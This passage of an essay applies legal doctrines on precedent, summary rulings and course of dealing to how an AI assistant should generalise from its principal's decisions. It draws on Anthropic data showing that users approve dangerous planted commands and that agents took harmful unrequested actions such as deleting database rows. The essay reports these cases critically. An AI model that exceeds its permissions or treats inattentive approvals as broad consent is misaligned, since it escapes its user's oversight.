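| A vendor, Friday, already moved once | Friday, vendor | Moved once | Must decline | Must decline |
| A vendor, Friday, first request | Friday, vendor | None | Must decline | Must decline |
| A colleague, Friday, already moved once | Friday | Moved once | Must decline | Open |
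| A vendor, Tuesday | Vendor | None | Open | Open |
| A vendor, Friday, contract about to expire | Friday, vendor | Expiring contract | Open | Open |

To accept the colleague's meeting because it has already moved once, the assistant would have to rank that fact above Friday. Under the reason model, Dana's refusal ranked Friday above it:

{moved once} < {Friday}

The assistant must therefore decline. Under the a fortiori model, her refusal established only that

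{moved once} < {Friday, vendor}

and this is compatible with an earlier postponement outranking Friday on its own. To see how, give Friday a weight of 3, the dislike of vendors 2 and the earlier postponement 4. These invented weights would have Dana decline the vendor's meeting, by 5 to 4, and accept the colleague's, by 4 to 3.

Under both models, the assistant may accept or decline the contract call, because Dana has never compared an expiring contract with anything. It could accept and rank the contract above Friday and vendor together, or decline and rank it below them, without contradicting her. If the call had already moved once, the assistant could not accept it just because it had moved, just as Jack could not rely on the dinner.

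The reason model requires every outcome that the a fortiori model requires, and some that it doesn't. The reason model is usually the better choice for an agent when the principal has explained a decision. Dana told her assistant why she was declining, and she would be surprised if it ignored her reason when a colleague wrote. The a fortiori model relies less on her words, which would be an advantage if the assistant had grounds to think she had typed the first excuse that came to mind.

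### Choosing the factors

The table depends on choices that are not part of either model. For example, a colleague counts only as someone who is not a vendor. If Dana feels she should make time for her team, "colleague" is itself a factor in favor of accepting. No earlier decision compares that factor with Friday, so the assistant could accept the colleague's meeting under either model.

An agent can be just as unsure whether a factor counts for or against a meeting. The vendor's rescheduling might count against the meeting, as a sign that the vendor wastes Dana's time. In that case, Dana refused a meeting that had nothing in its favor, and her refusal would bind the assistant only on Friday invitations that also have no listed factor in their favor. A principal's decision constrains an agent more when she gave something up to make it, and the agent may not know whether she did.

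Whether a new case differs also depends on how generally its factors are described. Suppose a vendor proposes a Friday when Dana will be at a trade fair and unable to write. The factor "Friday" is present, but "takes up writing time" is not. Some theorists hold that the binding part of a precedent is its justification, and their view handles this case well because there is no writing time to protect. Lamond objects that this view doesn't explain every kind of distinguishing. Sometimes the original justification still applies but a new fact outweighs it, as an expiring contract might outweigh a day's writing. The assistant therefore has to check both whether the justification still applies and whether a new fact outweighs it.

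Many factors also come in degrees. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, courts should consider the *extent* of the measures an owner took to protect a secret, and how easily others could copy it. Bench-Capon calls this a serious problem for models in which each factor is either present or absent. If Dana's assistant records only "already moved", it will treat a meeting that has been moved four times as if she had already considered such a case. CATO, a program that generates arguments about trade secret cases, handles some extremes with separate factors, such as one for information the owner disclosed to outsiders and another for information the owner disclosed in a public forum. The assistant could add a factor for repeated postponements, though it would have to decide how many are enough.

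### Almost any two cases differ

CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side, and each can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 possible descriptions of a case. Bench-Capon argues that this makes it far too easy to escape a precedent under the a fortiori model, and that the reason model only partly solves the problem.

We can see why by counting the cases that one precedent controls. Suppose a defendant obtained a secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken measures to protect it. Two factors favor the defendant, because the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders and it was available elsewhere. The plaintiff wins because of the deception. Under the reason model, this precedent controls a new case if there was deception and the defendant has no factors other than those two. The plaintiff's other 12 factors and the defendant's two can each be present or absent, so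 the precedent controls 2¹⁴ = 16,384 descriptions, or one in 4,096 of all possible descriptions. Under the a fortiori model, the security measures must also be present, so the precedent controls half as many.

Knowing the court's reason therefore only doubles the precedent's reach in this example. The 11 defendant factors absent from the precedent limit its reach far more, because the presence of any one of them lets a later court distinguish it under either model. These counts make precedents look weaker than they are in practice, since most real cases contain only a few factors and some combinations are impossible. But they do show that a precedent is easiest to distinguish by pointing to a factor it lacked. An agent can usually find some consideration that its principal has not yet ruled on, such as that the vendor is visiting from abroad or needs only fifteen minutes.

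Bench-Capon's remedy is to compare cases one issue at a time. In a trade secret case, a court might ask separately whether the information was valuable, whether its owner kept it secret, and whether the defendant obtained it wrongfully. Each question in his scheme depends directly on at most five considerations, so it has at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations. He estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle all the combinations for every question.

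This approach also lets a court use part of a precedent. The wrongdoing in *Mason* was a breach of confidence, but a plaintiff whose employee took a bribe could still cite the case to show that security measures outrank ease of copying.

Dana's assistant could likewise treat whether she is free on a given day and whether she wants to see the visitor as separate questions. Her refusal mainly concerns the first, so a visitor's job title would not be a relevant difference. However, Bench-Capon took much of his structure from the Restatement, and the assistant has no comparable source for Dana's calendar. If it invents the questions, it may separate things that she would weigh against each other. For example, she might give up a writing day for someone she badly wanted to see.

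CATO also has a procedure for challenging a proposed difference. One side cites a precedent, and the other points to a difference or cites a competing case. The first side then tries to show that the difference doesn't matter because another factor cancels it or plays the same role. For instance, if the precedent involved deception and the new case involves bribery, the plaintiff can reply that both are improper ways to obtain a secret.

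An assistant could run the same check before relying on a difference between cases. If it was inclined to accept a Friday call because the vendor's director had sent the invitation, it could ask whether that made the call interrupt Dana's writing any less. Bench-Capon warns that the procedure can also generate replies that make no sense to someone who knows the field, so choosing among them still takes judgment. Only experiments can show how well language models exercise that judgment.

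### When is a difference good enough?

A decision can be consistent with everything Dana has decided and still be a bad one. If a vendor promises excellent coffee, the assistant could accept a Friday meeting because of this new factor without reversing any ranking, but Dana would rightly be annoyed. Courts have the same freedom under the models, but Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, holds that a court must follow an applicable precedent unless it has a sufficiently good reason to distinguish it.

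Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, gives a more exact test. The new reason must tip the balance on the assumption that the earlier decision was correct. Perry illustrates this with *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that required doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. In Perry's deliberately simplified version, the law had closed half of the state's abortion clinics and had few if any health benefits, and the Court decided that these two facts outweighed the legislature's view that the law was beneficial overall.

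Four years later the Court struck down a nearly identical Louisiana law, although most of its members thought the Texas decision was wrong. In Perry's version, the second case contained no new factor, so the Court could not distinguish the first. Perry then imagines a third law that also protects patients by checking doctors' credentials. A court could uphold that law if it judged that this added benefit would change the result even assuming the Texas decision was right. It could not use the benefit as a pretext for acting on its belief that the Texas decision was wrong.

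An agent that disagrees with its principal faces the same temptation. Suppose the assistant would have given Friday a weight of 5 and the earlier postponement a weight of 8, leaving aside that the visitor was a vendor. It would have accepted the meeting that Dana declined. The vendor now asks again and offers to keep the call to fifteen minutes, which adds 1 in favor of accepting. The assistant's weights now favor accepting by 9 to 5, but they would have favored it by 8 to 5 without the offer, so if the assistant accepted, it would be acting on its old disagreement with Dana.

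If the assistant assumes that Dana was right, Friday must be worth more than 8, but it can't tell how much more. If it raises Friday only to 8.1, the offer of a shorter call is enough to change the decision, and so is almost any other small difference. Dana's decision would then bind the assistant only in cases almost identical to the first.

Lamond considers this danger for courts. Suppose a judge thinks that a precedent about personal property was wrong, and the new case concerns land. Lamond says the judge should ask whether this difference better justifies departing from the precedent than the original facts did. If nothing about land makes it special in this context, the judge must follow the precedent. By this test, the expiring contract is a strong ground for distinguishing Dana's refusal, but the good coffee doesn't count. The fifteen-minute call is harder to judge, because it would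 take up less of her writing day than an ordinary meeting but could still spoil a morning's concentration.

Larry Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. The invented weights show part of the difficulty, since Dana's refusal sets a minimum on how much she values her Fridays but no maximum. Some comparisons are still easy, because the assistant can see that a contract might matter more than a day's writing without knowing an exact weight.

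### Whose judgment decides?

In Lamond's account, a later court assesses the merits for itself rather than asking what the earlier court would have decided. An agent should not copy courts in this respect, because the merits of a Friday meeting depend on how Dana wants to use her Fridays.

Two stricter proposals suit agents better, though Lamond rejects them as descriptions of what courts do. The first, which he associates with Raz, is that a court may make only the exceptions the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. Aristotle similarly described correcting a general law as saying what the lawmaker would have said if present. The second proposal, from Frederick Schauer, is that courts should presume against distinguishing. Dana's assistant could combine the two by following her decision unless it has good grounds to think she would make an exception.

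In Horty's example, Jack has the same authority over the children as Jo, so he can decide for himself that homework matters. A babysitter would not have that authority. If Jo had told the babysitter that Emma could stay up because she was nine, and Max, who hadn't finished his homework, then asked to stay up too, the babysitter should think about what Jo would say, not what the ideal bedtime policy would be.

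The presumption also makes an agent easier to predict. Stevens describes a court that opened the way to compensation for emotional injury without trying to make clear when people could get it. One of its judges, Burke, protested that trial courts would have to separate one litigant from another by "artificial and unpredictable distinctions". Each distinction that Dana's assistant draws similarly makes the assistant harder for her to predict. If it tells her what difference it relied on, as in "I haven't declined this one, because the contract expires that day", she can keep up, and she can reject the distinction if she thinks it is a poor one.

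The expiring contract is a good enough reason not to decline the call automatically on the basis of Dana's earlier refusal, but the assistant doesn't have to accept it either. A court that distinguishes a precedent usually still has to decide who wins, whereas the assistant can pass the invitation to Dana. She has never weighed an expiring contract against a day's writing, so she should make that comparison herself, unless the vendor needs an answer before the assistant can reach her.

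## What can be learned from a decision made without reasons or attention?

Dana rarely explains herself as fully as she did about the vendor. On most days her assistant sends her a short question, such as "A recruiter wants a video call at 7 a.m. on Thursday. Decline?", and she taps "yes". The assistant then knows her decision but not her reason for it, or whether she thought about the request or just tapped the button while getting off a train.

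Missing reasons and missing attention are different problems. Dana may think hard about a request but not explain her answer, or she may answer without reading the request. Courts have separate rules for the two problems.

### A result without reasons

The US Supreme Court sometimes affirms a lower court's judgment in a single sentence, without hearing argument or writing an opinion. Lower courts must follow these summary affirmances, but the Court's decision in *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977) limits what they may infer from them.

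Bruce Bradley wanted to run for the Senate in Maryland as an independent. The state required independents to hand in signatures from 3% of its voters 70 days before the party primaries, which in a presidential election year meant about 230 to 240 days before the general election. Bradley fell short and sued. The trial court ruled for him because of *Salera*, a case in which another court had struck down Pennsylvania's 244-day deadline and the Supreme Court had summarily affirmed.

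The Supreme Court replied that it had affirmed the Pennsylvania judgment without necessarily adopting the reasoning behind it. Its affirmance stopped other courts from upholding the Pennsylvania law or disagreeing on "the precise issues presented and necessarily decided". But Pennsylvania had also given candidates only 21 days to collect signatures, and Maryland set no such deadline, so the trial court had to examine Maryland's law for itself. The Supreme Court (1979) later applied the same limit on what an affirmance settles in a case about signature requirements in Illinois.

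The Pennsylvania court had explained that it objected only to the early deadline and thought the 21-day period was valid. Even so, the Supreme Court would not let anyone assume that it had affirmed for that reason. Agents often put a principal in the Supreme Court's position by suggesting a reason for a decision. If the assistant asks "Decline this, since it's before nine?" and Dana taps "yes", she has agreed to decline, but perhaps because she doesn't want to talk to recruiters. The assistant should not record "Dana takes no calls before nine" as her rule, because it supplied the reason itself.

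Justice Brennan, who agreed with the decision, said that before relying on an unexplained ruling, a judge should read the papers in the earlier case to make sure it raised the same question, and then confirm that the result did not even arguably rest on some other ground. *Pressler v. Blumenthal* (1978) shows why the second step matters. A trial court had ruled that a congressman was entitled to sue but that his claim failed, and the Supreme Court affirmed without explanation. Justice Rehnquist pointed out that the Court had not necessarily agreed that the claim failed, since it might have thought the congressman had no right to sue. The same doubt applies to Dana's "yes" if she was already busy on Thursday.

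When the assistant doesn't know the reason for a decision, it has to treat every fact that could have favored declining as part of the decision, as a court would under the a fortiori model. The assistant should decline if the recruiter asks for another early video call on a Thursday, but Dana's answer doesn't determine what to do if the recruiter proposes 2 p.m. or a client asks for 7 a.m.

Under *Mandel*, courts should also read a summary ruling as applying established principles rather than creating new ones. The same advice suits an agent. If Dana said last month that she takes no calls before eight, the assistant can treat her "yes" as an application of that rule. But if she accepts one early call without comment, the assistant should not conclude that she has dropped the rule.

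### Questions nobody considered

The facts of a case can also raise a question that the decision doesn't address. In *Webster v. Fall* (1925), Webster, a member of the Osage Tribe, sued the Secretary of the Interior and two local officials over quarterly payments that the government was withholding. Nobody had served the Secretary with the lawsuit, and the Supreme Court ruled that it could not go ahead without him, because only he had the power to order the payments. Webster's lawyer cited earlier cases that the Court had decided even though the senior official was absent. The Court answered that nobody had raised the point in those cases, and that questions that "merely lurk in the record" do not become precedents.

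Suppose Dana approves the message "Send the revised budget to everyone invited on Thursday?" and the invitation list includes an outside contractor. The assistant can't infer that Dana is willing to show budgets to contractors, since she may never have thought about it. If the assistant notices the contractor before asking, it should mention the contractor in the question so that Dana can decide whether to include her.

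English courts have a rule for a more serious kind of oversight. The Court of Appeal normally follows its own past decisions, but in *Young v Bristol Aeroplane* (1944) it recognized an exception for a decision made *per incuriam*, or "through lack of care". In *Morelle v Wakeling* (1955), the court limited this exception mainly to decisions made in ignorance or forgetfulness of a statute or a binding precedent. A weak argument or a hasty judgment is usually not enough.

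Dana might approve a $900 flight because she has forgotten that her company requires a director's consent above $600. Her approval doesn't show that the limit has changed, and the assistant should not rely on it when it books the next trip. But the assistant should not quietly ignore her decision either. In 1971 the Court of Appeal declared that a House of Lords decision on damages was *per incuriam* and told trial judges not to follow it. The House of Lords rejected this the next year in *Cassell v Broome*, because a lower court may not use the *per incuriam* exception against a higher one. Dana's assistant should likewise leave the correction to her, and tell her about the limit before it books the flight.

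### The dispute over unexplained interim orders

American judges disagree about how far the Supreme Court's hurried, unexplained decisions apply to other cases. If a trial court blocks a government policy, the government can ask the Supreme Court to suspend, or stay, the trial court's order until the appeals are over. The Court usually decides such requests on short written arguments, without a hearing, and often gives no reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026).

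In May 2025 the Supreme Court issued a briefly explained stay, *Trump v. Wilcox*, that kept officials whom President Trump had removed from returning to their posts. Two months later it ruled in *Trump v. Boyle*, about three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Two lower courts had treated the new case as different from *Wilcox*, but the Supreme Court wrote that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" it. The Court added that interim orders do not settle the merits but do "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases", meaning a judge's latitude in deciding whether to grant temporary relief.

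Justice Gorsuch went further in August 2025, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*. In an earlier stay, the Supreme Court had said that lawsuits over cancelled government grants probably belong in a specialized court. A trial judge in Massachusetts decided a similar lawsuit anyway, noting that the earlier ruling was only temporary. Gorsuch argued that the reasoning in a Supreme Court decision binds lower courts at any stage of a case. Only Justice Kavanaugh joined his opinion, which is reproduced in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025).

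The law professor Stephen Vladeck, in *Emergency Orders as Precedents*, objects that many interim orders contain no reasoning to follow. He counts seven stays that the Supreme Court granted the Trump administration without explanation between early May and late July 2025. If the Court grants a stay because the plaintiffs had no right to sue, different plaintiffs may be able to bring the same claim, but if it grants the stay because the policy is lawful, they would probably lose too. A lower court that sees only the result can't tell which later cases are like this one. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Judge Tanya Chutkan declined to apply a thinly explained deportation ruling to another case for this reason.

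More than 175 former judges told the Supreme Court in March 2026 that its unexplained orders should not bind courts in other cases, according to SoCal Appellate's *Stare decisis amicus brief* (2026). McFadden and Kapoor (2026) had argued the opposite in a January essay, pointing out that the Supreme Court and lower courts across the country regularly rely on emergency decisions as binding precedent.

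The disagreement came to a head in April 2026, when all 15 active judges of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled on a case about Social Security records. A trial court had barred staff of DOGE, the administration's government efficiency office, from seeing the records. The Supreme Court had stayed that order in 2025, saying little more than that it had applied the usual four-part test. The government had offered three separate grounds for the stay, including that the plaintiffs had no right to sue.

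The Fourth Circuit set aside the trial court's order, but its judges disagreed about the effect of the stay. Vladeck, in *Ideology and Shadow Docket Precedent*, quotes Judge Richardson's view that interim orders "bind lower courts at the preliminary stage in like cases". Judge Wynn accepted that a stay binds as to its result, but wrote that "without reasoning, its reach extends no further than its result". The majority ruled that the plaintiffs had the right to sue. Vladeck points out that this ruling would contradict the stay if the Supreme Court had granted it because it thought the plaintiffs had no such right, and nobody outside the Court knows whether that was the reason.

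In excerpts that Vladeck reprints, Judge Wilkinson defends short orders by arguing that only the Supreme Court can keep federal law uniform, and that a stay gives lower courts time to reflect. These are good reasons for the Court to act quickly, but they don't help a lower court work out what the Court decided.

Gorsuch and Wynn disagree less than they first appear to, because Gorsuch wanted lower courts to follow the reasoning in an order that contained some, while Wynn objected to inventing reasoning for an order that had none. The Supreme Court's later rulings don't resolve their remaining differences. The docket entry for the Supreme Court's *No. 25-845* (2026) records that in April 2026 the Court reversed a decision on Texas's electoral map "for the reasons set forth" in its earlier stay. Roll Call's *Supreme Court wipes out lower court ruling against Texas redistricting* (2026) calls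 this unusual, but the earlier order had given reasons.

*Mullin v. Doe*, decided in June 2026, concerned immigrants with temporary permission to stay in the United States. The Supreme Court had twice let the government end that permission for Venezuelans, but lower courts had continued to block similar decisions about other countries. This time the justices heard argument and explained in a full opinion why the statute bars most lawsuits over these decisions. A lower court with a case about another country can now apply that reasoning.

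A decision maker may also have good reason to say little. Justice Barrett has said that writing full opinions at this early stage "risks a lock-in effect" when the Court later considers the case properly. Dana might similarly answer in one word because she wants to deal with today's invitation without making a rule. If so, an assistant that builds a rule from her answer defeats her purpose.

*Boyle* still contains a sensible warning for agents against relying on trivial differences between cases. If Dana declines one recruiter's request for an early video call and another recruiter asks for the same thing the next day, she will not want her assistant to treat the request as new just because it comes from a different recruiter. An unexplained answer should settle the same request if it comes again, and count as evidence about requests that closely resemble it.

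The Fourth Circuit case also raised the problem of decisions made on a false record, which matters even more for agents. After the Supreme Court granted its stay, the Justice Department corrected six material misstatements it had made to the trial court. Judge King argued that the false record was no basis for the appeal, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat S. Ct. Interim Orders* (2026). In court, the opposing side can challenge a false statement, but when an agent asks for approval, its principal usually sees only the agent's own description of the act. If Dana approves "Delete the duplicate folder?" and the assistant then discovers that the folder is not a duplicate, it no longer has her permission.

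### How closely do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence on this question. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks the user for permission before certain actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

A careful person will approve nearly every command if nearly every command is safe, so the 97% figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The contrast with plans hints at carelessness, but a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject it just to ask for changes.

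A better test is to ask for permission to do something that no careful user would allow. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

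The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed nothing there could do real damage. That would make them less careful than ordinary users. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often.

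Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It published the results while announcing that an automated check, called auto mode, would replace most permission prompts by default. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, so worse results from the human testers strengthened the case for the change. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic designed and reported the comparison.

These limits make the exact percentages unreliable as estimates for other people and tasks. The general finding is that a large share of people will approve something harmful if it arrives in a stream of routine requests. This is easier to believe because it agrees with Yan's experiment, in which a human had explicitly approved most of the agents' overreaching actions.

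### What a reflexive approval permits

If Dana approves an act without reading the question properly, the assistant still has her permission for that act, as long as it described the act accurately, because the decision was hers to make. Similarly, when an appeals court affirms a ruling without explanation, it settles the dispute between the parties even if other courts learn very little from it. If an approval counted only when the agent was sure that the principal had paid attention, nobody could approve anything with a tap. An agent should still check again before doing something drastic if it has good reason to think the principal misread the question.

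Her approval says much less about what she would want next time. Let w be the probability, before the assistant asks, that Dana wants the act. Let d be the probability that she refuses an act she doesn't want. If she always approves what she does want, then after a "yes" the probability that she wants it is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − d))

The table starts from w = 50%. The first three values of d come from the testers, and the last is an invented value for a plan that Dana reads closely.

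| Situation | How often she refuses what she doesn't want (d) | Probability that she wants it, after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 51% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 54% |
| Early in a session | 17% | 55% |
| A plan she reads closely | 90% | 91% |

A "yes" from someone as inattentive as the average tester barely changes the estimate. A "yes" to an ordinary request could change it even less, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a mildly unwelcome act is harder to spot.

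The assistant can learn far more from a refusal than from an approval, because someone who approves by habit has to break the habit to say no. Suppose Dana refuses 13.6% of the acts she doesn't want and, by mistake, 1% of those she does want. After a refusal, the probability that she wants the act falls from 50% to about 7%. The assistant still doesn't know her reason, so it should read the refusal as narrowly as a court reads a summary affirmance.

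An agent should therefore record both the principal's answer and how she gave it. "Approved deleting the March drafts; 58th request of the day, answered within a second" is a more useful note than "Dana is happy for me to delete old drafts". The speed of her answer is a reason not to apply it to new cases, though it doesn't prove that she failed to read the question, since some questions take only a second to read.

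### Are users who click through simply content?

Perhaps Dana approves everything because she is satisfied with how her assistant works. Reading a hundred harmless requests is a poor use of her day, and she may have reasonably decided to accept an occasional mistake. If so, her clicks show a general wish for the assistant to get on with its work, and an agent that dismisses them as inattention ignores that wish.

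Some users clearly don't mind what the agent does. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. But those users chose that mode, whereas a user who clicks through prompts has left the checks on. Users also reject more than a third of the plans the agent proposes, which counts against the idea that they generally don't mind what it does.

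Anthropic's analysis of real sessions offers some further evidence. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Few people would be content with a damaged database, but the grading doesn't show how these users felt about the result. Flagged sessions also aren't typical, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

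So the objection is probably right about some users, and an agent can't tell which ones from the clicks alone. Even a contented user's clicks don't support a wider permission. Dana may stop reading the requests because everything the assistant has proposed has been sensible. If it treats her trust as permission to attempt riskier things, it removes her reason for trusting it. The assistant can find out what she wants by showing her a list of the week's approvals and asking which it may do without approval in future.

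## When do repeated decisions become a standing preference, and when does it lapse?

When Dana answers "yes" or "no" without explaining why, her assistant learns little beyond what to do with that request. But she answers dozens of these questions a month, and a run of similar answers may reflect a general preference. The assistant has to judge when it may stop asking her and when it should start again.

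### One decision or a consistent series?

In common-law systems, a single decision can bind later courts, but civil-law systems such as those of France and Germany treat legislation as the primary source of law and give past cases weight only when enough of them agree. Fon and Parisi describe this doctrine, called *jurisprudence constante* (roughly, "settled case law"), in *Judicial Precedents in Civil Law Systems*. Courts disregard case law that is split. Once the decisions on a question are uniform enough, courts take them into account, and the more uniform the decisions are, the more persuasive they become. Even then, a later court may treat the question as settled but doesn't have to.

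The two traditions were once closer. In the 17th and 18th centuries, English judges saw themselves as finding the law rather than making it, and a precedent gained authority as later courts reaffirmed it. The rule that a single decision formally binds later courts was established only by the end of the 19th century.

Civil-law countries gave cases this lower rank partly because reformers distrusted the courts, which the French king had manipulated before the revolution. Dana's assistant has no such reason to discount a single decision, because Dana has full authority over her calendar. If she says "I keep Fridays for writing", once is enough. Repeated decisions matter more when she gives no reason, because several unexplained answers may settle a question that one leaves open.

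Ten of Dana's answers are usually weaker evidence than ten judgments, however. Ten courts have presumably each considered the question, whereas Dana may have thought about it once and then answered nine times from habit. Suppose that she always approves acts she wants and, like the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, refuses only 13.6% of those she doesn't. If the assistant starts at 50% and she approves the same kind of act k times, the probability that she wants it is

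1 / (1 + 0.864ᵏ)

The formula gives 61% after three approvals and 81% after ten, but it assumes that she has a fresh chance of noticing the problem each time. If she stopped reading after the first request, the other nine approvals add no evidence.

Fon and Parisi also model how a line of cases changes. Let L be the share of all past cases in which courts accepted a type of claim, p the same share among recent cases, and π a threshold of at least one half. The case law supports the claim if L ≥ π, opposes it if 1 − L ≥ π, and is otherwise split. L moves toward p as new cases are decided. In the model, judges respond to both the case law and recent fashion. A claim's chance of success rises when both favor it, falls when both oppose it, and stays the same when they conflict.

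An assistant also needs to track both the overall rate and the most recent answers. Suppose Dana has declined ten Friday invitations in a row, and her assistant treats a preference as settled when at least 80% of her answers agree. If Dana accepts the next two, she has still declined 10 of 12, or 83%. An assistant that looked only at the overall rate would miss the change in her recent answers.

### Conduct that nobody objects to

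Two tests from American private law are closer to the assistant's position, because they concern two parties with repeated dealings. One comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial transactions that the states have enacted. Under Maine's version, *Course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade*, a "course of performance" exists when a contract gives one party repeated occasions to perform and the other, knowing what the performance is and having an opportunity to object, accepts it or lets it pass without objection. For example, if a bakery's contract calls for delivery "on Monday morning" and the shop has accepted bread at seven for months, their conduct helps show what the phrase means.

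The code doesn't set a required number of occasions. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, which reprints the official comments on an earlier version of the provision, says one occasion is not enough. It also notes a case in which a jury could reasonably rely on two occasions on which a seller had given a buyer price protection.

The other test comes from the law on human agents. In *Bronson v. Chappell* (1871), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that an agent's appointment can be implied when the agent acts and the principal recognizes or acquiesces in those acts. The same facts set the limits of the agent's authority.

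An Arkansas case shows why the principal's knowledge matters. John Holman, a local insurance agent, told a wholesale company that its insurance against theft by a new collector began the day it applied. A week later the collector disappeared with several hundred dollars and the company's car, and the insurer refused to pay. Holman said he had been granting such temporary cover for ten years.

Butler (1937), in *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc*, accepted that, in general, a principal who acquiesces in a series of acts authorizes similar acts in future. But the insurer's general agent had not known what Holman was doing. The evidence showed that Holman had told it about such cover only once, which was not a series. Holman's written authority also excluded this kind of contract. Butler contrasted an earlier case in which an insurer had for years knowingly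 let a local agent make fire insurance effective at once, and so had to honor a policy it had not yet delivered.

The Iowa Court of Appeals reached the opposite result in *Fort Dodge Creamery v. Commercial State Bank* (1987). A farm manager had endorsed checks payable to three companies and deposited them in his own management account. An officer of all three companies knew about the practice, since he had endorsed a check drawn on that account, and the companies had not repudiated similar transactions. The court ruled that the manager had implied authority, noting that silence can count when a person would be expected to speak. Unlike the written terms in the Arkansas case, the companies' written agreement was consistent with their silence, since it told the manager to collect the proceeds and keep his percentage.

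Dana's assistant could easily make Holman's argument, since it has been declining recruiters for months and nobody has complained. If Dana never saw those refusals, her silence is no evidence that she approves. If the assistant listed them in a short weekly summary that she reads, her silence is some evidence. It is much weaker evidence if the refusals appeared on line 40 of a log.

### Three refusals and ten

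Together, these doctrines suggest five questions for an agent. How many decisions are there? How varied were the circumstances? Did the principal know what she was deciding or accepting? Could she easily have objected? Are there contrary cases?

Suppose Dana has declined three Friday meetings with vendors, saying only "no" each time. Over four months, the number of Friday meetings she has declined rises to ten, including meetings with two colleagues, a recruiter and a journalist. She also accepts two Friday lunches.

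| Question | After three refusals | After ten refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Enough to suggest a pattern | A long series |
| Variety | None: all vendors, all Fridays | Several kinds of visitor, still all Fridays |
| Knowledge | She answered each request, perhaps without much thought | She twice asked who was calling, so she read at least some of them |
| Chance to object | Yes, she made each decision herself | Yes |
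| Contrary cases | None, but only vendors had asked | Two lunches |
| What the assistant may infer | She declines vendors on Fridays | She declines Friday meetings, but not necessarily lunches |

Three refusals are probably enough for the assistant to stop asking about ordinary vendor meetings on Fridays, since a mistake would usually do her little harm and she can correct it, but they are not enough for it to turn away the journalist.

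Repetition and variety do different work here. A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next case will go the same way. If Dana has declined s of n similar invitations, and the assistant began with no idea how often she declines them, the estimate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After three refusals out of three, the estimated chance of another refusal is 80%, and after ten out of ten it is 92%. Ten refusals of vendors would therefore make the assistant more confident that the principal will refuse the next vendor, but not that they will refuse a colleague.

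The assistant also has to leave its own decisions out when it counts the principal's. Suppose Dana declined three Friday vendor meetings and the assistant then declined seven more based on those three. If it records "ten Friday vendor meetings declined", it will treat its own inference as evidence that the inference was right. The seven later refusals show what Dana wants only to the extent that she knew about them and had a real chance to object. The record should therefore show who made each decision.

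### Preferences the principal states as rules

Dana can establish a standing preference without repeated decisions by stating a rule. If she says "No meetings on Fridays" even once, the assistant must follow it, and she doesn't have to decline ten invitations first.

Dana's later conduct can still show what her rule means. Under Maine's statute, courts should read a contract's express terms and the parties' conduct as consistent whenever that is reasonable. Similarly, if Dana keeps accepting Friday lunches after stating the rule, the assistant can take "meetings" to exclude lunches. When the terms and conduct can't be reconciled, the express terms take priority, followed by the parties' conduct under the present contract, their conduct under earlier contracts, and the custom of the trade.

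A similar order would suit an agent. Dana's instructions about her calendar take priority over what she has let the assistant do with it, which takes priority over how she handled an earlier task, such as travel. General assumptions about what busy people want come last.

However, under the code, repeated conduct can also show that someone has waived a term, or given up insisting on it. If Dana accepts four ordinary Friday meetings in a row without mentioning her rule, she may have stopped caring about it. An official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's text favors treating ambiguous conduct as a waiver, rather than as evidence of what the term always meant, when this is needed to keep a contract flexible and avoid surprise. Someone who has waived a right can often reinstate it. By analogy, the assistant could treat the four acceptances as exceptions and ask Dana whether she wants to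 keep the rule. It should not conclude that "no meetings on Fridays" always allowed ordinary meetings.

### Does a saved permission express a general wish?

Users of Claude Code can save rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written such a rule for the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as one allowing every Python command. Interpreter rules are nearly as broad, because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything.

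Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who had written a rule had given the agent close to unlimited permission; otherwise, about half had. Either way, very broad rules seem to be common.

The case for taking these rules at face value is that the users wrote them, which is more deliberate than tapping "yes". An agent that kept asking about Python would also defeat the purpose of the rule. Some users surely know how much they have allowed and are happy with it.

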